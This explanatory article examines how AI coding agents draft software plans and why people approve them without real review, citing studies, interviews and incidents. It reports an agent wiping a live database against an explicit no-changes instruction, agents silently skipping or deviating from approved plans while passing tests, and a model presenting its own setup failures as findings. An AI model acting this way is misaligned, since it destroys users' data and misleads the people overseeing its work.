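# Risks of directing software development through AI-generated plans without human oversight

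## What it means for an AI to set a software project's direction

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read a codebase (the files that make up a program), edit those files, run commands and work without step-by-step instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Older coding assistants completed a line or answered a question while a programmer did the rest, but a coding agent can build a whole feature from a request. This requires deciding what the feature should do, which parts of the program it affects, what order to do the work in and when it is finished. Agents now make many of these decisions in a written plan, which a person may or may not read, and a mistake in the plan can carry over into whatever the agent builds from it.

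In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub is where a large share of the world's programmers keep their code, and a pull request is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code. GitHub counted 110 million agent-drafted requests in September, roughly six times the March number. These figures measure who drafted the code, but not who chose what it should do. One agent's draft may follow a plan that an engineer argued over for a day, while another may follow a plan that no person opened.

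### One request, from sentence to code

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers use coding agents to plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. One feature was a Trash that would hold deleted bookmarks so that users could restore them. The ticket, the written request the developers received, required restored bookmarks to keep their lists, tags and favourite status, and trashed bookmarks to stay out of ordinary views and search. Automatic emptying of the Trash was optional.

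Karakeep has a web interface, a server, a database, a search system and background workers, and a change to how deletion works can affect several of them. So the agent first reads the relevant files, searches for the code that depends on them and runs commands to trace how data move between the interface and the database. It then drafts the plan, a document that lists the files to change and explains how to change them. One plan in the study proposed marking a deleted bookmark with a deletion date and leaving its entry in the search index. Searches would skip the marked entries, and restoring a bookmark would make its existing entry searchable again.

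The developer then reads the plan, asks for any changes that seem necessary, and approves it so the agent can go ahead. One participant asked for a Trash that holds bookmarks for 30 days and shows how many days remain. The agent revised the plan, and the finished interface displayed a countdown to deletion. The ticket hadn't specified 30 days; the participant happened to think of it while reviewing the plan. If the participant had said nothing, the agent could have picked a number or left out automatic emptying.

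Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans (two from each developer) without human help, editing the files and writing their own tests. The researchers afterwards ran a fixed set of tests on the results, 15 for the Trash and 13 for the other feature, and every implementation passed. One passed even though the agent had stopped after the server-side work and never made the web and mobile changes in its plan. The tests covered database and server behaviour but not the interface, so a project that relied on them alone to decide when work was finished would have counted that implementation as complete.

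### Direction, plan and code

A project's direction is its high-level choices: what to build, for whom, with what architecture, in what order, and what counts as done. A plan is the agent's written proposal for what it will build or change and how, made before it writes the code. Errors can enter in the direction, the plan, or the code, and they look quite different in each.

An agent would make an error of direction if it treated the Trash as a way to save storage and set it to empty every night. The ticket was about people who use Karakeep as a long-term memory and sometimes delete things by accident. Even if the plan were sound and the code flawless, these people would still lose their bookmarks, only a day later than before.

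When the plan contains an error, the aim stays the same but the steps for reaching it are wrong. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before the study, and one described a plan that relied on connecting to another piece of software. A network restriction made that connection impossible. The agent had missed the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki.

Code can have errors even when the plan is good. A participant working on the Trash wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code that handled bookmarks, and the accepted plan had them all use a single shared module. The agent built the module, connected one of the places to it, and patched the others individually across 34 files. This version also passed all 15 tests, but whoever next has to change how Karakeep retrieves bookmarks will have more work to do.

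A reviewer can find the neglected module by comparing the code with the plan. That comparison won't reveal the missed network restriction, because the code would match the plan, and to catch the problem with the nightly emptying, the reviewer needs to know why anyone wanted a Trash. The boundary between direction and plan is not sharp. The 30-day limit, for example, is a detail of one feature and also a decision about what users may lose. The distinction is useful because plans often contain unlabeled decisions about direction among the file names and commands, and a reader who checks only the technical steps will approve those decisions too.

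A shorter request leaves more of the project's direction to the agent. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) gives the example "add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the person often doesn't learn which ones until the work is well under way.

### From plan mode to planner agents

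Developers can hand over these choices to different degrees. The most cautious arrangement in common use is plan mode, in which a coding agent researches a task and writes a plan, then waits for approval before it edits code. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined Claude Code's version in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* and found that the mechanism is simple. The agent writes the plan as an ordinary text file, with no special structure, in a folder set aside for plans. When plan mode begins, Claude Code adds instructions to the model's input that forbid editing any other file, and it repeats reminders as the work goes on. The instructions also suggest that the agent first read code and ask the user questions to understand the request, then design an approach, check it against what the user wanted, and write the final plan. When the plan is ready, the agent calls a tool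 that reads the file and shows it to the user.

Under those instructions, the agent must include "only your recommended approach, not all alternatives" and keep the plan short enough to scan. This makes the plan quick to read, but reviewers don't see the alternatives unless they ask.

Plan mode has probably become stricter. In December 2025, Ronacher found that the editing tools remained available in plan mode and that only the wording of the prompt discouraged the agent from using them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to the source code stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permission checks. At the approval step, the user can let the agent proceed on its own, approve each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

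Letting the agent proceed on its own usually means using "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions before they run and blocks some, such as those that go beyond the request or appear to follow hostile instructions in something the agent has read. This check does not cover whether the plan suits the project, and Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks "where you trust the general direction". Most interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, so the user sees a plan for approval only if they switch on plan mode or, as Ronacher noticed, the agent enters it unprompted.

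Specification-driven tools have the agent start drafting earlier in a project. A specification states what the software must do, and the tool derives a plan and a list of tasks from it. In GitHub's version, Spec Kit, a person describes in general terms what they are building and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification that covers who will use the feature, what problem it solves for them, and what success looks like. The person then names the preferred technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent uses both documents to list small tasks that it can build and test separately before it writes any code. GitHub tells users to check each document for omissions as well as mistakes before going on to the next.

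This delegates more than plan mode does, because the agent now drafts the definition of success as well as the plan for reaching it. It also gives the person more places to object, though whether anyone does depends partly on the settings. Kiro, a development tool from Amazon Web Services, produces a similar set of files for requirements, design and tasks, and can then run independent tasks at the same time. Its documentation, *Specs*, also describes a "Quick Spec" option for features the team already understands well, which generates all three files without stopping for approval. The files exist either way, so their presence in a project folder is weak evidence that anybody reviewed them.

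When planner agents direct a project, they keep adding to the plan as work proceeds, so nobody can read all of it before work begins. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, ran hundreds of agents on single projects. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file. They held on to tasks for too long, got in each other's way, and tended to make small, safe changes and leave the hard problems untouched. Cursor then separated the roles. Planner agents explore the codebase and keep creating tasks, and they can start further planners for particular areas. Worker agents carry out the tasks without considering the wider project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue.

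The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that in a later version of the swarm, planners wrote no code and workers did no planning. A person provides the goal, such as building a web browser from scratch, and agents decide what to build next, how to divide the work and whether to continue. The results so far range from code that went into a product to code that still needed careful review. Cursor found that the main constraint in the later experiment was describing the intended result accurately, as one would expect when a single description provides all of the human direction.

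### When nobody oversees the plan

Planning-stage oversight means that a person examines the direction and the plan, and can change or reject them, before the work begins. People also oversee agents at other stages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who configured agents in advance, planned with them, monitored them as they ran and reviewed the results. All 17 already used agents in their jobs, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One would expect these developers to have relatively careful habits, but even they aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect.

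The definition has several requirements, so oversight can be missing in more than one way. Sometimes nobody sees the plan, as can happen with Kiro's Quick Spec or with a group of planner agents that issues new tasks through the night. Sometimes a person rubber-stamps the plan, approving it without looking closely enough to find a serious error. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues admitted to skimming plans, limiting their time on them or just passing them through.

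A careful reader may also lack the knowledge needed to judge the plan. Someone who had never heard of the network restriction could not have learned of it by reading the text closely, and another practitioner spoke of constraints that existed only "in someone's head". Or the reader may lack the power to act on what they find. A developer who receives a technical plan for a feature that others have already promised to customers can change how the agent builds it, but may have no say in whether it should exist. Only the plan that nobody saw will look like a lapse in the project's records, because the others were all marked as approved.

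All of these are planning failures, in which the agent follows a plan that is wrong. An unauthorised action is a different kind of fault. In July 2025, for example, an agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building apps with AI, wiped the live database of its user Jason Lemkin. Hackaday reported that the agent had a written instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission.

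## How errors get into an AI-generated plan

The Replit agent broke a written instruction. Planning failures usually start earlier and attract less notice because the agent hasn't broken any instructions. The request left out a detail, or the agent never saw an important document, and it wrote a complete plan anyway. It can fill these gaps with assumptions about the code, the users or the organisation, which look much like facts in the written plan.

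### Choices the request leaves open

Coding agents make many of the choices that a request leaves open without telling the user there was a choice. *Unsupervised Work* (2026), written by the developer of the coding agent Acolyte, gives everyday examples, such as whether to create a new file or extend an existing one, and whether to rewrite the code that calls a function or put an adapter (code that translates between the two) in front of it. Either option may be fine, but the user sees only the result. On one occasion, the agent chose plain text over a standard structured format for its tool calls, the messages through which it asks other software to do something. The receiving code had to take the text apart by pattern matching. Nothing broke, but undoing the choice later took nearly a week.

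That is one developer's experience, from an essay arguing for a different way of planning, and it doesn't show how often silent choices go wrong. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing information matters, using 100 test tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files. A second language model plays the client and answers questions from the full requirements, and a third checks those answers before the agent sees them. The agent can ask any number of questions, but once it chooses to stop, the conversation closes and it builds the software alone. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test, meaning every check that the program does what the client required.

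The researchers put two models through three versions of this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs when it couldn't talk to the client, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Each model's programming ability was the same in all three versions, so the gains came from knowing more about what the client wanted.

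The 6% probably overstates the harm that guessing does in ordinary work. The acceptance tests start each program in a fixed way and expect inputs and outputs in a fixed form, so an agent that never learned those details could fail even if a client would have accepted its software after a small correction. Missing requirements also cannot explain every failure, since a quarter of Luna's attempts failed even with nothing withheld. The gap between guessing and having every requirement is still very large, and asking the client questions closed only 62% of it for Luna and about half for GLM-5.3 Flash.

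### Constraints the agent cannot read

An agent bases its plan on what it can open, which usually means the codebase, the documentation stored with it and perhaps the web. Code records what a system does, but seldom why it does it or what the organisation has promised to others. The network restriction that made one plan impossible was recorded in another team's wiki, so an agent with access to that wiki might have found it. An agent can't find a constraint by searching if it exists only in a colleague's memory.

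One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said the main blind spot in planning with agents was "whether the right context was set." That depends partly on the person who writes the request, who has to work out what the agent doesn't know. People find it hard to list what they take for granted. An engineer who has worked around the same restriction for three years may no longer think to mention it.

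Clients don't state everything at the start either. Li and colleagues went through the original conversations between clients and freelancers and noted when each requirement missing from the first request came up. In conversations that had such requirements, on average 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest came up later. These were long jobs, with at least eight milestones each, and the records don't show when the freelancers began to write code, so some of the late requirements may still have arrived in time. But a plan that an agent wrote and a client approved on the first day would probably have lacked several of them, even if both had been careful.

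### Whether agents ask

Asking the user is the obvious remedy, but Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people and often left gaps in a request unresolved. Several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) now test this skill. *ClarEval* (2026) uses programming problems that a language model has made unclear by removing a necessary constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The model keeps the lost detail as the reply to give if the agent being tested asks for it. For example, if the original problem called for a list in descending order, the altered version may omit the order, and the agent has to notice that it is missing.

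ClarEval instructs the agent to ask questions when a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details, and SWE-Clar requires it to clarify matters such as how the client will run the software. Scores on both benchmarks therefore measure how well agents ask questions when told to. Agents probably do worse when a person types a quick request without such an instruction. The results may apply better to plan mode, since Ronacher found that Claude Code's instructions for it also suggest asking the user questions.

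Even with the reminder, the nine models that Li and colleagues tested completed between 39% and 67% of the jobs, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing the most. To find out how much of the failure came from misunderstanding the client, the researchers copied each agent's conversation with the client into a separate run, where the agent only answered questions about the requirements. In a made-up booking example, a question might be which cancellations qualify for a refund. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the 512 questions across all the jobs, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 71.8%.

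Agents' misunderstandings tended to show up in the software. When an agent answered a question about a requirement correctly, the program it had built met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. Omissions from an agent's explanation were less serious than errors. In one list-filtering task, the agent didn't mention what should happen when nothing matched, but its program handled that case correctly. A detail missing from a plan therefore gives a reviewer reason to ask about it, but doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

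Even when the simulated client fully explained a requirement that was missing from the request, the agent gave a wrong answer 3% to 6% of the time. A real client would probably explain less well, because the simulated one knew every requirement, replied at once and had a checker to correct its drafts.

It also never tired of questions, whereas real users do, and they soon stop reading if an agent asks about everything. Researchers have therefore begun to count unnecessary questions as well as missed ones. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. Such differences suggest that the request left something open, but *CONTRA* (2026) notes that the method produces many unnecessary questions. CONTRA screens the candidate questions first and uses each answer to choose the next one or to stop. In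 a comparison on ambiguous programming problems, with the same underlying model, it identified more of the necessary questions than either of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands. It also scored higher on F1, a measure that penalises both unnecessary and missed questions.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to favour questions relevant to the task that the user can answer. On software tasks with incomplete descriptions, it matched GPT-5's performance, at 36.8%, and asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Both results suggest that part of the weakness lies in how agents choose their questions, which training and better software can improve. Questions only help if the user can answer them, though, and the person who wrote the request may know no more than the agent.

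The questions an agent asks can also introduce errors. *Unsupervised Work* objects to the multiple-choice questions that some tools present, because the agent has already done the thinking and narrowed the options before asking. A user who picks the best of three designs may never learn that a fourth was possible.

### The usual solution, and too much of it

When an agent lacks information about a requirement and doesn't ask for it, it tends to assume the usual one. A language model learns from a large body of existing code, so its first design for a login page is likely to resemble most login pages. This is a good default for most projects, but it leads to errors when a project has an unusual need that the request doesn't make clear.

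Suppose a hospital wants staff to sign in to a tablet that a whole ward shares. A plan that used the common design, with a password and an emailed reset link for each person, would look competent to anyone who compared it with other login systems. But nurses who pick up the tablet dozens of times in a shift would soon leave it signed in under one name, and the hospital would lose its record of who did what. To foresee this, the plan's author, human or machine, would have needed to consider how nurses use the tablet during a shift.

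Agents also add precautions that are standard in larger or more critical systems. Early versions of Acolyte added retries, alternative paths and defensive checks that its developer had not requested. The code worked, but the additions changed how the system behaved. Each precaution guards against something that might plausibly fail, which makes it awkward for a reviewer to object to any one of them.

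Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026) shows how far this can go. Jochen Lillich, who runs Monospace Mentor, a training and mentoring business, had started a side project named Greenhouse, an interactive website that connects to the live-streaming service Twitch. A coding agent wrote most of the code, while Lillich set the product vision and guided the engineering. In August 2026, after the Twitch connection had gone live, the agent suggested a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. Lillich had once worked as an operations engineer, largely keeping systems running, and resilience sounded like a good idea to him.

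In its statement of the goal, the agent called for "one durable subscription ownership record that persists through credential cleanup", along with a "safe cleanup tombstone" and "independent EventSub operation fencing". Twitch uses EventSub to notify other websites of events. The other terms come from distributed systems, in which many machines must work together even though any of them may fail. A tombstone is a marker that shows the rest of the system that a record has been deleted, and fencing stops an out-of-date process from overwriting the work of a newer one. Lillich understood none of this but approved the task because he assumed that the agent did.

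The first attempt took hours. A separate agent then reviewed the code and judged it too flawed to salvage. Lillich told the coding agent to split the task into smaller pieces and try again, and a few hours later this appeared to have worked. The agent had written a great deal of new code, with tests, that seemed to cover every situation Twitch and the website could conceivably encounter. One part handled the case where Twitch issued an access token but the website failed to store it.

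By now the code looked too complex for a simple website, and Lillich asked for a critical review of whether it was useful enough day to day to justify maintaining it. The answer, in Lillich's paraphrase, was "Heck no", so a day's work had gone into something Greenhouse didn't need.

When asked where it had gone wrong, the agent said its own distributed-systems language had led it to make refinements far beyond what the site needed. It had known that Greenhouse was not safety-critical but had not let that limit the design. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one fits the order of events, since the inflated wording came before the design.

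Splitting the task probably did more harm than the original approval, because good engineering practice can keep a bad plan going when it would otherwise have failed. The first attempt's failure might have led Lillich to ask why a small website needed anything so difficult. Lillich treated it as a problem of method instead, and splitting the task made the work easier without addressing whether it was needed.

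### Whether the work is worth doing

The problem with the Greenhouse task emerged when somebody asked about its value, after the code had been written. The agent that had proposed the work then judged it harshly. Asking on the first morning might have prevented the problem, but the agent might also have defended the idea when it was only a paragraph long. The later request was for a critical review, which invites criticism, and by then there was a large amount of code to criticise.

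An agent given a task normally treats the decision to do it as settled. It rarely has the information to reopen that decision, such as how many users want the feature, what else the team could do with the time, and whether a simpler change would satisfy the same people. The benchmarks on clarifying questions don't test whether an agent can judge if a task is worth doing. Every job in SWE-Clar began with a client who was willing to pay for it, and an agent gets no credit for advising against the work.

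Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has come closer by giving models work from its own staff, including deciding what is worth investigating and how. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would have, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no human help.

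*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders of that round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment on other models, and it set the limit on how much text they could produce so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The error began with an unexamined assumption about the limit at the planning stage. GPT-6 Astra did not go back and check the limit when the results came out strange.

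In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

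Most of these were not software plans, and a handful of tasks from one organisation can't show how agents plan in general. Still, the habits are recognisable. An agent that reuses existing ideas gives the hospital ward an ordinary login page, and one that relies on its first attempt has little reason to compare two designs before writing up one. If models also favour their own work, asking an agent to check its own plan offers less protection than it seems to.

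The models did well on clearly defined tasks. In October, the leading models were strongest at coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one in a single try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Models could also suggest promising research directions, but they had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In November, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

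Agents are better at coding than at judgement, which makes planning errors harder to notice. A capable agent can build a misguided feature that works and passes its tests. If its coding were as weak as its judgement, the feature would usually be broken.

### Ten assumptions

A plan can contain many assumptions, each quite safe, and still be more likely to go wrong than it looks. Suppose that one rests on ten of them, each with a 95% chance of being true, and that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

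0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an AI-generated plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. With twenty such assumptions, the chance rises to about 64%. For a plan with ten assumptions to have a 90% chance that all of them are true, each would have to be about 99% certain.

Real assumptions are seldom independent, because many of them come from the same reading of the request. In an extreme case, all ten follow from a single belief about who will use the software, and that belief has a 95% chance of being right. Each assumption is still 95% likely to hold, but now all ten hold in 95% of plans and all ten fail in the other 5%. The average number of false assumptions per plan is still one half. When assumptions are independent, plans with any error have 1.25 false assumptions on average, which somebody may be able to repair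 one at a time. In the extreme case, every faulty plan has ten false assumptions and needs replacing.

Dependence between assumptions can also lower the chance that all of them hold. If no two could be false in the same plan, the ten 5% risks would add up, and all ten assumptions would hold only half the time. The chance that all ten hold can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the 60% figure is for independent assumptions. A reviewer who knows which assumptions share a source can start with that source instead of checking the list in order, since one question about the intended users may settle most of it.

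The 95% figure is an illustration, and the calculation treats every failure as equally serious, although a wrong guess about a button's wording does far less harm than a wrong guess about whether users can recover deleted data. The calculation also covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to list. The Greenhouse ticket's details about ownership records and cleanup may all have been correct, but the ticket rested on the false assumption that a small website needed them. Someone listing the ticket's assumptions could easily have missed that one.

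## Why people approve plans they have not tested or understood

Many people, like Lillich, approve plans they don't understand. Reviewers can run finished code and see whether it fails, but they can judge a plan only from its text and their own knowledge of the project. Where they lack that knowledge, they have to rely on how plausible the plan sounds.

### How a wrong plan can look right

When human colleagues wrote design documents, numbered phases and exact file names usually meant that somebody had spent days on the problem, so readers had reason to take polish as a sign of care. An agent built on a language model can give every plan the same polish within minutes, whether or not the content is correct.

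Much of the detail in a plan may also be accurate. Agents read the codebase before writing a plan, so the files and functions they name usually exist. A reviewer who checks a few and finds them all has good evidence that the agent can search a codebase, but almost none about whether users want the feature or the company's network will allow a connection.

A plan's assumptions rarely appear as claims that a reader could dispute. For example, the step "fetch exchange rates from the finance team's server" assumes that the program is allowed to connect to that server and that the rates on it are current. Because the step is worded as an instruction, a reader is more likely to ask whether it is clear than whether its assumptions are true.

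The practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. Checking for understanding is much easier because the reviewer usually wrote the request and can compare it with the plan in a minute or two. But the agent based the plan on that request, so the plan will tend to match it even where the request left out something important.

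In research on automation, over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude, and people's behavior doesn't always match their trust. A person's trust is calibrated if they trust the system when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

### An experiment with flawed and correct plans

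*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge better when to trust an AI assistant if they help with the planning. The study analysed results from 248 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person used an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

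The researchers varied whether participants could edit the assistant's plan before it acted, and whether they could check and correct each action as it carried out the plan. This made four groups of about 60 people. All four groups started from the same six plans, three of which had flaws.

For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan the researchers had scored 5 out of 5, or distrusted one with a lower score. In every group, participants' trust was calibrated only about half the time. A person who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have been calibrated exactly 50% of the time.

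In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one.

The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, as participants had learned in a tutorial, so it always left out one of the transactions. Without edits, the plan failed every time, yet 80% of one group and 89% of the other trusted it.

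The measure is too strict for some other tasks. The credit card plan scored 3 out of 5, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time on its own, so trusting the plan was not unreasonable. The currency plan is better evidence of over-reliance because it could not have worked as written.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other. On four of the six tasks, including all three that began with a correct plan, editing made the plans worse on average. The harm was greatest on the alarm task, where the assistant, running on its own, set the alarms correctly for 95% of people who had left the plan alone and 75% of those who could edit it. Being involved in planning did not make people's trust better calibrated on any task, and it made their trust less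 well calibrated on the alarm task.

He and colleagues think plausible writing may explain the misplaced trust. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The explanation is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't compare plausible plans with clumsy ones, so it can't show how much the writing mattered.

The results may not apply well to software development. The participants were unfamiliar with the system, earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan, and lost nothing if the assistant sent money to the wrong place. A developer who will have to maintain the code knows more and has more reason to care. The model is also several generations old, and a current one would probably have separated the two transactions. But better models do not remove the problem. If most plans are correct, a reviewer who trusts all of them will usually be right and will get little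 practice in noticing the incorrect ones. The results for the alarm task also suggest that the better the original plan, the more likely a reviewer's changes are to damage it.

### Revising a plan and choosing between plans

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people judge a plan better after sending it back for changes. Its 30 participants evaluated plans for puzzles in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. In one part, they read a plan by the language model GPT-4o, picked one of two lines, and had the model rewrite everything from that line on. They then decided whether to accept the result. Half of the language model's plans were wrong by design.

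After the rewrite, average trust in the planner rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Participants judged an average of 1.38 out of two plans correctly, compared with 1.52 in the version without revision. Neither trust nor accuracy differed significantly between the two versions, so chance could explain both differences. The trust comparison is also weakened by a difference in feedback. Participants in the version without revision learned whether each plan was correct before giving their second trust rating, and learning that a planner is wrong half the time would lower most people's trust. The safest reading is that asking for a rewrite did not detectably help people spot errors.

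The same study found that explanations improved accuracy to 1.76 out of two, a significant difference. However, the explanations stated whether the plan was right, and participants read them before deciding. An agent can't provide such an explanation if it hasn't detected that its plan is wrong.

People also have trouble telling which of two plans will help them more. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. Before each question, participants saw two plans and chose the one they expected to help more. They then followed one of the two, assigned at random, step by step. The researchers could then compare the plans people preferred with the plans that helped them answer quickly and correctly.

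The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. People also did about equally well with the plans they had chosen and the ones they had rejected, so they were not simply choosing the plans that worked better for them personally.

Participants tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. On trivia questions, they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, although repetition did not make a plan more helpful. They liked familiar methods too. One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked for the average number of three-point shots per game. Both plans for solving it were valid. Most people chose the one that worked with the season's totals and divided by 15 at the end, and 30% of those who followed it got the answer right first time. The other plan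 was easier to carry out because it divided by 15 at the start, and everyone who followed it got the answer right.

Some flaws appeared only when a person tried the plan. For a question about which sport the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, play, one plan relied on a single web search, which led to an irrelevant page. A reader could not have predicted this from the plan's wording. Similarly, someone reading a software plan may not be able to tell that a service will reject the connection.

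These participants chose between two plans that were usually both sound, which is harder than spotting a bad one. The researchers also included comparisons in which one plan was clearly wrong, and they excluded only seven people for failing these or other attention checks. The results suggest that a reader's belief that one workable plan is better than another is weak evidence that it is, but they don't suggest that people will approve any plan.

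This matters for training models as well as reviewing plans. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge and has usually learned from human preferences. Balepur and colleagues tested six reward models. On the trivia questions, the reward models agreed with people's preferences 60% to 66% of the time, but only 51% to 53% of their picks were the plan that helped. The gap was less consistent for maths. A planner trained on such scores could become better at writing plans that people like without becoming better at planning, though the researchers did not test this by training one.

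### What developers do with plans

The evidence from software is more directly relevant but less controlled. Felder and colleagues interviewed their ten practitioners to inform the design of a new interface for reviewing plans. Nine worked at large software companies and one was a student with industry experience. Five said they had accepted plans they did not fully understand, including four of the six who skimmed or rushed their reviews. They often did so because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result instead. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another would read at most a page of a plan before accepting it.

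A third practitioner described getting into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan, after many requests for confirmation from the agent. Constant requests for approval can therefore undermine the review they are meant to prompt.

The researchers found these people through their own professional networks, and ten interviews are too few to show how common this is. The interviews do show that experienced developers approve plans without understanding them, often knowingly.

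Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, has published larger numbers. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) describes HULA, a system that Atlassian's engineers used on their own work. An engineer picks a Jira issue, a written description of a task. A planner agent then identifies the files to change and proposes how to change them. The engineer can edit this plan or ask for a new one, and must approve it before a second agent writes any code. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that engineers used the system on 663 issues in two months.

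HULA produced plans for 527 of those issues, and engineers approved 433 (82%) of them. The system then generated code for 376 issues. Engineers turned 95 of these into pull requests and merged 56, so about one approved plan in eight led to HULA code being merged into Atlassian's products.

Approving a plan was the only way to see the code, and it committed the engineer to nothing, so some engineers may have approved plans they doubted just to see what would happen. The code could also have been poor even though the plan was sound. Poor code therefore doesn't show that an engineer carelessly approved a bad plan.

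An approval rate can't settle this, because it mixes two kinds of decision. Let *g* be the share of plans that are good, *a* the chance that a reviewer approves a good plan, and *b* the chance that they approve a bad one. Then:

approval rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

If 82% of plans are good and reviewers make no mistakes, they approve 82% of plans, and *b*, the share of bad plans they approve, is zero. If reviewers read nothing and approve 82% of plans at random, *b* is 82%. If 70% of plans are good and reviewers approve all of those, they must also approve 40% of the bad ones to reach 82%. Rubber-stamping raises *b*, but nobody can calculate *b* without knowing which plans were bad. The plan-then-execute experiment is useful partly because the researchers knew this. For the currency plan, the equivalent of *b* was at least 80%, although it measured trust, not approval.

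Takerngsaksiri and colleagues offer some clues about *g*, the share of original plans that were good. Before the rollout, they ran HULA without human help on 369 issues that Atlassian's engineers had already completed. On average, the planner found only 30% of the files that the engineers had changed. A different solution might involve different files, but many of HULA's first drafts seem to have been incomplete. In a later survey, 41% of engineers agreed that the plans accurately matched the issue descriptions. Fewer than 82% of the original plans were therefore probably good. The engineers may have fixed the rest before approving them, which the system allowed, or they may have approved some without fixing them.

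### Whether reviewers grow less careful

A change in the approval rate over time can be more informative than the rate itself. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months in 2025. These people reviewed code, not plans, but if their attention fades when they can run the work, it could also fade when they have only a description.

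Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth, a fall of 22%. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

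Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have been under pressure from a growing backlog, as the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become habituated, checking less because nothing bad had happened. The researchers favour habituation, arguing that people who had only gained confidence in the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

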